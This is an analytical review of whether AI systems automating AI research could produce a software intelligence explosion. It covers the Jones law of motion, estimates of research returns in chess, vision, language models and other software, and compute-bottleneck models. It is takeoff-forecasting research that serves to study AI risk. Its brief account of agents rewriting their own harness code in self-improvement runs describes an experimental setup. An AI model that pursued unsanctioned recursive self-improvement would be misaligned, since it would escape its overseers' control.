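# Self-improving agent experiments and historical algorithmic progress as evidence on research returns

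## What returns to research are and why takeoff forecasts depend on them

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could do the research that makes AI systems better, so that each generation helps produce the next. Forecasts of AI "takeoff", the transition from systems about as capable as people to systems far more capable, differ widely on how long it would last. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress would speed up if AI systems did the research, or fade as the easy discoveries ran out. The answer depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how much progress an added unit of research effort produces in the long run, given that later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones.

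The argument that AI progress will speed up dates from the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But this does not follow from the premise alone, because each machine might design a better one while the improvements became smaller, or took longer to find, at every step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that even full automation of AI research may produce no explosion if ideas get harder to find, or if research runs short of some input that the machines cannot supply. Whether an explosion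 occurs depends on the size of these effects, and economists have had a model for them since 1995.

### The Jones law of motion

The model has two main variables. One is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training an AI model) needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A doubles when the same capability takes half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, equivalent to between nine and ten doublings of A. This measure misses some progress, since a new system may do things that no earlier system could do with any amount of compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from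 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes such progress by convention. It counts a new capability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would.

Research effort, R, is the combined input to research, including human researchers, the compute they use for experiments, and the compute that runs any AI researchers. Because these inputs are measured in different units, Cunningham and colleagues add up their growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. If a laboratory spent 40 percent of its budget on staff, whose number grew at 50 percent a year, and 60 percent on experimental compute, which grew at 100 percent, its research effort would grow at 80 percent. The weights are right only if the laboratory divides its money sensibly among the inputs.

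The economist Charles Jones proposed the relation between A and R in 1995, with the productivity of a whole economy in mind. Others have since applied it to computer chips, farming, medicine and software:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which efficiency improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g_A, which is easier to work with:

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

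The constant θ sets the units and the general pace, and it drops out of the comparisons that matter here.

The exponent λ reflects how much progress is lost when many people work in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the progress made in a given year if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or must wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit the Jones law to data, cites a meta-analysis that found the loss to be fairly strong across many fields.

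The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A doubles while research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves at β = 1 and drops to a quarter at β = 2. At β = 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a research staff of constant size can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. A negative β would mean that past discoveries help later ones so much that growth speeds up even with a fixed human staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that evidence from fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors is strongly against a negative β.

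With β above zero, then, constant effort means slowing growth. At β = 1, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after it four. To keep growth steady, effort itself has to grow. Suppose it grows at a constant rate, g_R. Growth in A is steady only if R^λ · A^(−β) stays constant, which requires the push from rising effort to offset the drag from rising difficulty exactly:

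λ · g_R = β · g_A, and therefore g_A / g_R = λ/β = r

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort in the steady state, which economists call "balanced growth". If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. When efficiency grows faster than r times the growth rate of effort, difficulty rises faster than effort and progress slows. When efficiency grows more slowly than that, progress speeds up, so growth tends toward the steady state in both cases. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) uses the same relation for a whole economy, whose long-run growth equals the growth of its research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

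It is often more useful to read r a second way. On a balanced path, A is proportional to R^r, so a permanent doubling of effort eventually adds r doublings of efficiency to those that would have happened anyway. Off that path, dividing the growth rate of A by that of R does not give r, and Erdil and colleagues warn that this shortcut can be wrong by a factor of three or more. They also say the law should be used only if exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in A.

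### Harder ideas and high returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard evidence that β is positive. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it, and finds that this has fallen across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

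In the working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report that US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to maintain its growth rate. Research productivity has also fallen for corn, soybean and wheat yields and on most of the medical measures. It has risen on one of two measures for cotton and in a minority of firms.

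Falling research productivity is some evidence against an intelligence explosion, because it rules out the version in which constant effort sustains constant growth. But a steep fall is compatible with a high r. Research productivity falls at a rate of β times g_A, so its decline depends on how fast the field is advancing as well as on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that for chips, research productivity falls at about 7 percent a year while transistor density grows at 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls at about 5 percent a year, but output per unit of input grows at only about 1.5 percent, so β is 3.4. Assuming λ = 1, r is 1/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

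So the field with the sharper fall in research productivity has a much higher return. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because the industry added researchers faster than any other sector, and each discovery left fewer easy ones to make.

### When AI systems supply the effort

In all these cases research effort grew for outside reasons: firms hired people and governments paid for laboratories. Automation could change where the growth comes from. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computers stays the same. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, and R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the growth equation, and folding the constant of proportion into θ, gives

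g_A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress keeps accelerating even if human labour and compute stay fixed. If β is greater, the growth rate falls as A rises. Since r = λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1, where the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. The figures for chips and for the whole economy fall on opposite sides of this line.

Successive doublings of A take longer and longer when r is below the threshold, and less and less time when r is above it. Under the same assumptions, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, or 2^(β−1) times as long when λ = 1. In that case, r = 0.5 means β is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At r = 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. The table shows the results for several values of r, with a first doubling of 30 days.

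| r | β (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Days to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 930 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 296 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 73 |

Only r determines whether progress speeds up, but the rate of acceleration also depends on λ. At r = 2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71, so progress accelerates much more gradually for the same return to research.

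Forethought illustrates the mechanism with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and later ones are shorter still. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, because the number of researchers exactly doubles. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, r is about 0.63 if the number of papers needed triples each time, and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

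Progress can be very fast even when r is below the threshold. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes longer than the last, but in the table efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months if the first doubling takes a month. A forecaster who was sure that r was below 1 would therefore have grounds to reject an explosion, but not a year of very fast progress. Above the threshold, the model predicts too much growth. At r = 2 the doublings shorten so quickly that A would become infinite within 102 days, which no real process can do. Forethought accepts that r must fall toward zero as software nears the limit of what a fixed stock of hardware can do, and nobody knows how far that limit is above the first fully automated research systems. A forecast therefore needs the value of r at the time of automation and for some time afterward, but every existing estimate describes an earlier period.

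The assumption that research effort (R) rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A) is also questionable, and it does not follow from the Jones law. Algorithmic efficiency, as defined here, concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an automated research force depends on the compute needed to run one. Training and running efficiency have tended to improve together, but one can improve without the other. Research effort also includes experiments, and with fixed hardware, a laboratory can run more of them only to the extent that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. However, effort might rise more than proportionally if a more efficient laboratory trains more capable automated researchers instead of running more copies of existing ones.

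The value of r needed for acceleration depends on how effort responds to efficiency, A. If effort rose only with the square root of A, growth would be proportional to A^(λ/2−β), and acceleration would require r above 2. If effort rose with the square of A, r would only need to exceed 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate this response separately from r. An r of 1.4, for example, isn't enough to determine whether growth would accelerate without some view of how effort responds.

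The model also assumes that better algorithms improve the research force immediately, while in practice a better system may need months of training before it can do any work. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the next system more capable. This seems a fair answer to the claim that training time rules out an explosion. But the delay means that the shortest doubling times in such models shouldn't be read as calendar predictions.

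### Three bodies of evidence

Self-improvement runs most resemble the process in dispute. An agent here is a language model plus a harness, the code that controls the model's prompts, memory, tools and search. During a run, an agent rewrites its own or another agent's code, tests the result on a benchmark and keeps the versions that score better. The experimenters observe the score after each round of changes, over days or weeks, for one codebase and usually one family of tasks. The model's weights normally stay fixed. A run therefore traces a short stretch of the curve relating progress to effort, for a small part of what goes into A. When the curve flattens, good ideas may have become scarce, which would bear on β, or scores may be near the benchmark's maximum.

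Historical estimates of algorithmic progress cover a whole field over years or decades. Researchers work out how much less compute later systems needed to match the performance of earlier ones, then compare this with growth in the number of researchers or in spending to estimate r. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates range from about 0.8 to 3.5 for various kinds of software. Historical estimates are the most direct measure of the long-run quantity in the Jones law. But they describe research done by people while the supply of computing power was growing quickly, and the efficiency figures are inferred from incomplete data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

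Uplift studies measure how much AI help multiplies a researcher's or engineer's output or speed. Some studies time individuals on tasks that last hours, others survey staff about their recent work, and others track a whole laboratory's output over months. They all provide evidence on how much research effort AI adds, and therefore on the link from A to R that the threshold assumes, but they provide little evidence on r. Suppose AI help permanently doubled a laboratory's research effort, with λ = 1. Progress would at first be twice as fast for any value of r, then slow toward its old rate as the added effort used up the easier ideas. The lasting gain in efficiency would be a factor of 1.4 at r = 0.5 and a factor of 4 at r = 2, but measurements of speed from only the first weeks could not distinguish the two cases.

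## Estimates from the history of algorithmic progress

Estimating r from historical data requires a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, a measurable proxy for research effort, and a method for fitting the Jones law to both. No archive records efficiency or effort directly, and most of the disagreement about r comes from how people estimate them. The fitting method matters less, though in one well-documented case it changes the estimate of r by a factor of three.

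### Measuring efficiency

Models improve because laboratories use more training compute and use it more efficiently. Growth in efficiency is the improvement that extra compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of efficiency growth.

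The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. Forethought cites work at OpenAI on image recognition, where matching the best system of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The method needs several models at nearly the same level, and there are few such sets of recent language models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, efficiency would multiply by 5^12, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind a widely used index combining many benchmarks into one capability score, warns against extrapolating from such pairs. Its own direct comparisons still give yearly efficiency gains ranging from a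 factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median near 10, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

A statistical model can draw on many more systems, because they need not match in performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance is loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as the number of parameters in the model, N, and the amount of training data, D, increase:

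loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

The data determine the constants a, b, p and q. To model algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of data count for more in later years. They replace N with N·e^(mt) and D with D·e^(nt), where t is years since a reference date. If m were 0.5, a model would perform like one 1.65 times as large built with the methods of the year before. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so efficiency grows at the rate m + n and doubles every ln 2/(m + n) years.

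They compared about 90 variants of this equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The variant they chose gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Later writers round the factor to 3. The figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, such as tuning the model and teaching it to reason at length.

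The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If small laboratories make up for scarce compute with better methods, the fit overestimates that rate. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that this assumption could inflate an estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

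### Choosing a measure of effort

Most studies measure research effort by counting people. Erdil and colleagues use the number of distinct authors publishing on a subject, which they take from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers. For computer vision, they count everyone who published a paper that OpenAlex labels as both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Cunningham and colleagues instead combine compute with total staff at the leading AI companies, which grew by a factor of two to three a year in the early 2020s.

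Progress in computer chess is unusually well documented. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of tests completed each day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project. They convert gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency by asking how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. A gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players, equals one doubling of efficiency.

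### Fitting the Jones law

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but the result can be badly wrong away from a balanced path. In Stockfish's case, efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. A full fit to the same data gives 0.83. The fitted exponents imply that rising effort could have sustained efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so most of the observed growth was temporary.

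Near the balanced path, the Jones law implies that such a surplus of actual over sustainable growth shrinks at the rate λ·g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort, so half of it disappears in ln 2/(λ·g_R) years. For Stockfish, that is nearly eight years. If effort tripled every year (g_R = ln 3 ≈ 1.1), half the surplus would disappear in under eight months at λ = 1 and in 19 months at λ = 0.4. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this reasoning to justify treating AI as already on a balanced path. If effort on language models has grown that quickly, the simple ratio is much safer to use for them than for chess.

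A series of monthly or yearly figures allows a regression. In logarithms the Jones law is a straight-line relation,

log g_A = log θ + λ · log R − β · log A

and ordinary least squares can estimate λ and β separately. Efficiency has to rise in every interval, however, because zero or negative growth has no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, which rules the method out for the whole economy. The regression also struggles to separate λ from β when efficiency and effort rise in step. In the US data their correlation is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 yearly observations then carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three unrelated ones would. The estimate of r can survive this. An estimate of how sharply progress would accelerate cannot, since that depends on λ as well.

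Erdil and colleagues contribute a family of models that add chance to the law. They restate the law in terms of A^β, which rises at a rate proportional to R^λ. The process runs faster when more people are at work, and the amount of progress at each step varies randomly. This variation can include jumps, which are needed for chess because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters that make the recorded history most probable.

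With enough data, this is the best of the methods, but it is sensitive to assumptions about luck. Two versions of the model give substantially different values of r, although they differ only in whether people working at the same time share the same luck.

For most kinds of software, the record contains only one average growth rate, which is too little for maximum likelihood, so Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference instead. They start from a very broad spread of values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.03 to 37, and give more weight to values that make the observed average likely. Even one observation narrows the range considerably. But one data point isn't enough to check whether the model fits, so the resulting intervals understate the real uncertainty.

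### Estimates by domain

The table gives the results, with the simple ratio for comparison. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and greater efficiency here means the system needs less practice at Atari games. SAT solvers determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under simple numerical constraints.

| Software | Record of efficiency | Central r | Range | Simple ratio |
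|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 observations, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
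| Language models | Tripling every year | 1.0 | 0.54–1.51 | 1.0 |

The first five rows come from Erdil and colleagues. Their ranges cover 90 percent of the probability, and the chess range is derived from a standard error of 0.15. The last row is a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They give no interval, so the range here comes from applying the same division to Ho and colleagues' 95 percent interval for efficiency, and it ignores any error in effort. Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that put r for language models at least as high as for vision.

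Four of the six central values are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with one sentence from another paper's abstract, which states that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives most weight to chess because its data are by far the best. The Stockfish figures also concern the efficiency of running the program, which is the right kind for the threshold at r = 1, whereas the vision figures concern training and the reinforcement learning figures concern practice. Forethought prefers vision because deep learning for images resembles the technology at issue much more than a chess program does.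 The chess estimate falls slightly below the threshold, while the vision estimate, which comes from a more relevant field but poorer data, falls above it.

The Bayesian medians are also less independent of the simple ratio than they look. Erdil and colleagues chose their starting assumptions so that joint exponential growth in efficiency and effort would be the typical case, and for vision and reinforcement learning the medians nearly equal the ratio. Balanced growth did not hold in chess, the one field where the data could test for it. A similar correction would lower the vision estimate to about 0.5. That is probably too pessimistic, because the number of authors in vision nearly doubled each year and a temporary surplus would have faded much sooner than in chess. Still, the 1.44 estimate depends on the assumption of balanced growth.

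### Forethought's case for a return above 1

Forethought makes the fullest argument that r is probably greater than 1. It defines r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort (all the research done so far), rather than of current effort. The two definitions agree if λ = 1. They also agree whenever effort grows exponentially, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate.

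Forethought cites doubling times for training efficiency that range from 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. For language models, it estimates a doubling time of about six months. This falls between the eight months that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining and the 3.6 months it has taken, since 2021, for the cost of running a model of fixed quality to halve. The 3.6-month figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so it overstates the contribution of software.

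To estimate r, Forethought starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimates and checks them against progress in algorithms of every kind. On large problems, the median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year over several decades, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. The ratio of these rates gives an r of 4, though Forethought advises being especially cautious about this figure.

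It then makes two upward adjustments. Better post-training, better code around the model and faster running all multiply the gains from better pretraining, and Forethought thinks counting them could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, could plausibly double it again. Applying both adjustments in full would raise r from 1.4 to 5.6. Forethought's best guess is lower, at about 1 to 4, which would still be comparable to its estimate of 5 to 7 for computer chips.

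The value of r might be lower by the time AI systems can do all the research. Forethought sees no reason for the limit on software, where r would reach zero, to lie just above human ability, since people are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible ones. The first automated researchers will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of inefficiency left to remove. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't show how r would change along the way, and it could drop below 1 long before progress reached any physical limit.

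The adjustments are harder to accept than the starting point. The factor of two for new capabilities is a judgement unsupported by measurement. Adding the gains from post-training to output also requires adding the people who produced them to input. Otherwise r rises only because the estimate omits some of the input. A count of laboratory staff already includes those people, but a count of computer vision authors does not.

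Forethought also greatly reduces its estimate of r, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and a takeoff on fixed hardware would not provide it. Its best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2, a range whose geometric midpoint is the threshold of 1. The claim that r probably exceeds 1 is therefore much stronger for past research than for a takeoff on fixed hardware, which is where the threshold matters. Forethought accordingly calls a software explosion "at least decently likely" but is not confident that one would happen.

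### Three times a year or ten

Researchers dispute how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the rate using METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They first estimate how much the time horizon rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes made by nearly the same methods. They then use this result to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms in the historical trend, and estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

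Cunningham and colleagues say this figure covers both pretraining and post-training, since it is based on what finished agents can do. Epoch AI classes it as mostly pretraining, because companies publish so little about their post-training compute. The slope comes from only 30 data points, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence decisive.

Epoch AI's best guess in 2026, a judgement based on the literature, is about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The main reason it is above 3 is post-training. On some difficult science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute, and the estimate from Ho and colleagues does not include that gain. A simple comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower estimate of 2 to 5 times a year. A small open model released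 in 2025 used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scored far higher on a broad exam-style benchmark.

If research effort triples every year, then on a balanced path r is ln(x)/ln(3), where x is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. This gives r = 1 if efficiency also triples each year, and about 2.1 if it grows tenfold.

| Estimate | Coverage | Yearly factor (range) | r if effort triples yearly (range) |
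|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.8–5.3) | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole stack, through time horizons | 3.5 (2–40) | 1.1 (0.6–3.4) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 (2–50) | 1.6 (0.6–3.6) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 (2–50) | 2.1 (0.6–3.6) |

The ranges in the second and third rows come from Epoch AI's survey of the literature. All four ranges include values above and below the threshold.

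Changing the yearly factor from 3 to 10 multiplies r by ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, because r is proportional to the logarithm of that factor. This holds for any given growth rate of effort. Epoch AI expects a larger effect, with estimates of r rising several-fold.

The 10-fold figure also overlaps with Forethought's adjustments. If pretraining and post-training each improve efficiency threefold a year, together they improve it ninefold, which doubles r. Forethought's factor of up to two for gains that multiply together makes the same correction, so a forecaster who starts from 10 and then applies the factor counts post-training twice. Part of the adjustment for new capabilities also double-counts, since a time horizon or a broad index already reflects many of those capabilities.

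Finally, the growth rates of effort and efficiency must cover the same years. A yearly tripling of effort is reasonable for the years up to 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues pair it with an efficiency estimate from that time. Effort may have grown faster since then. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share started small, so total effort grew by far less than 100-fold. But if effort had been growing fivefold a year, a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency would imply an r of 1.4, instead of the 2.1 implied by a yearly tripling.

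### How far the measures of effort can be trusted

Ideas move between fields. Residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network and are now standard in language models, came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers excludes the people who developed them. Companies also draw on the work of academics who aren't included in their headcounts. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure matters most in a young field, where the narrow measure starts from a low base and grows much faster than the broad one.

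Those who think r is high can reply that this error makes estimates of r too low. Outside effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the leading companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Suppose that outside research carries half the weight in total effort and grows by 30 percent a year, while the companies' effort triples. Total effort then grows at a rate of 0.68 instead of 1.1, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 1.6 instead of 1. The reply is sound, but the higher r applies to the effort of the whole field. In this example, a company that used AI to multiply its own effort by ten would raise the total by a factor of only 3.2.

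Headcount is a poor guide to the number of researchers, because a growing company also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. The error matters less when research effort includes compute as well as staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. With a weight of one third on staff and two thirds on compute, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 0.95 if research staff triple each year and 1.07 if they double. If effort were measured by staff alone, the same change would raise r from 1 to 1.6.

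Average researcher quality may also fall when a field expands quickly, because the newest recruits may contribute less than those already there. Doubling the number of authors or the spending then less than doubles effective effort. Dividing spending by researchers' wages, as Bloom and colleagues did for the US economy, corrects for part of this, but the uncorrected part again makes r look too low. Counting only authors and ignoring experimental compute makes r look too high, because it attributes to researchers progress that depended on growing hardware.

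A single average is also compatible with many histories. Efficiency in computer vision could have doubled every nine months throughout the decade, or much faster at first and more slowly later, which would imply a lower long-run return. Cunningham and colleagues cite the smooth historical record of algorithmic progress as grounds for assuming balanced growth. For language models, however, Ho and colleagues built a constant exponential trend into their equation, so the smoothness is partly an assumption. They also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well.

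The best defence is Whitfill and colleagues' argument that fast-growing inputs return a field to its balanced path within months. This works for a long period such as 2012 to 2023, but it is less convincing for the years since, because Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up with the rise of post-training. If reasoning models made new, easy improvements available, the 10-fold figure includes a temporary gain and the r derived from it is too high. If effort surged and efficiency has yet to catch up, that r is too low.

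These estimates also all assume that the chosen measure of effort affects progress. Erdil and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement and test whether the data rule out λ = 0, the case in which effort makes no difference. The data rule it out for Stockfish (p = 0.004) but not for the US economy (p = 0.13). For Stockfish, the model with effort also predicts the last fifth of the record somewhat better than the one without it. Even there, causation may run in both directions, because developers may work harder when a line of research looks promising. Separating the two effects would require an outside event that affected progress only by changing the amount of testing, and Erdil and colleagues could not find one.

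One can fairly argue that the true λ must be above zero, whatever a noisy series shows, because algorithmic progress requires research, but this doesn't justify using author counts to measure that research. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, the efficiency record is a single number, so even the test that the chess data passed is impossible.

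## How compute, data and training scale change the historical estimates

Most of these estimates measure research effort by counting researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year, both for experiments and for final training runs. An estimate of r can therefore be right about the past but too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware. Training data also improved over the same years, and it is unclear how much further automated researchers could improve it.

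### Experimental compute as an input

If automation gave a laboratory a thousand times as many researchers but no new computers, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before. Research effort would still rise a great deal if careful thought could replace experiments, but hardly at all if every idea needed a test that used a lot of compute.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. A high σ means that one input easily stands in for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into the Jones law by writing research effort as a function of experimental compute, K, and labour, L:

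R = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as L grows and R approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ)·K. If σ is above 1, R grows without limit as L grows. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^γ · L^(1−γ), in which adding labour always raises R, but by less each time.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ equals 1, it becomes r·(1−γ) > 1, because only the labour part of research effort grows. If σ is below 1, such acceleration would require a negative β, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible and which evidence from other industries contradicts.

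A value below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed-up, but that ceiling may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the ceiling for several values, giving compute and labour equal weight. The table adds speeds from the same formula for finite amounts of labour, and ceilings for a compute weight of two thirds, which is roughly compute's share of spending at AI companies. All speeds are multiples of the starting pace and assume that λ = 1 and that ideas have not yet become harder to find.

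| σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 316 | none | none |

With equal weights, estimates of σ from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. One estimate, for US manufacturing, is 0.7. But the weights matter nearly as much as σ. At σ = 0.83, raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

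### Two opposed estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They assume that each firm chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for its research, so they can infer σ from how the mix responds to relative prices. The data are rough because headcounts include staff who do no research, some wages come from job advertisements, and the price of compute is the rental rate of the chips that each firm probably used.

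They fit two versions of the model, both starting from the fact that staff took a shrinking share of research spending. In the first version, the input is raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to labour. Firms still spent a larger share of their money on it, so they must have been replacing labour with compute, and σ comes out at 2.58. In the second version, the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to labour, because the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Firms spent a larger share on them anyway, which suggests that they could not replace them with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding more of these experiments would contribute nothing.

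Even after allowing for errors in the data, the two estimates of σ are each more than two standard errors from 1, one above and one below, although with only four firms the standard errors are not very reliable. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 therefore depends on the choice of model. One argument favours the second model. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the regression should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but the estimate changes completely.

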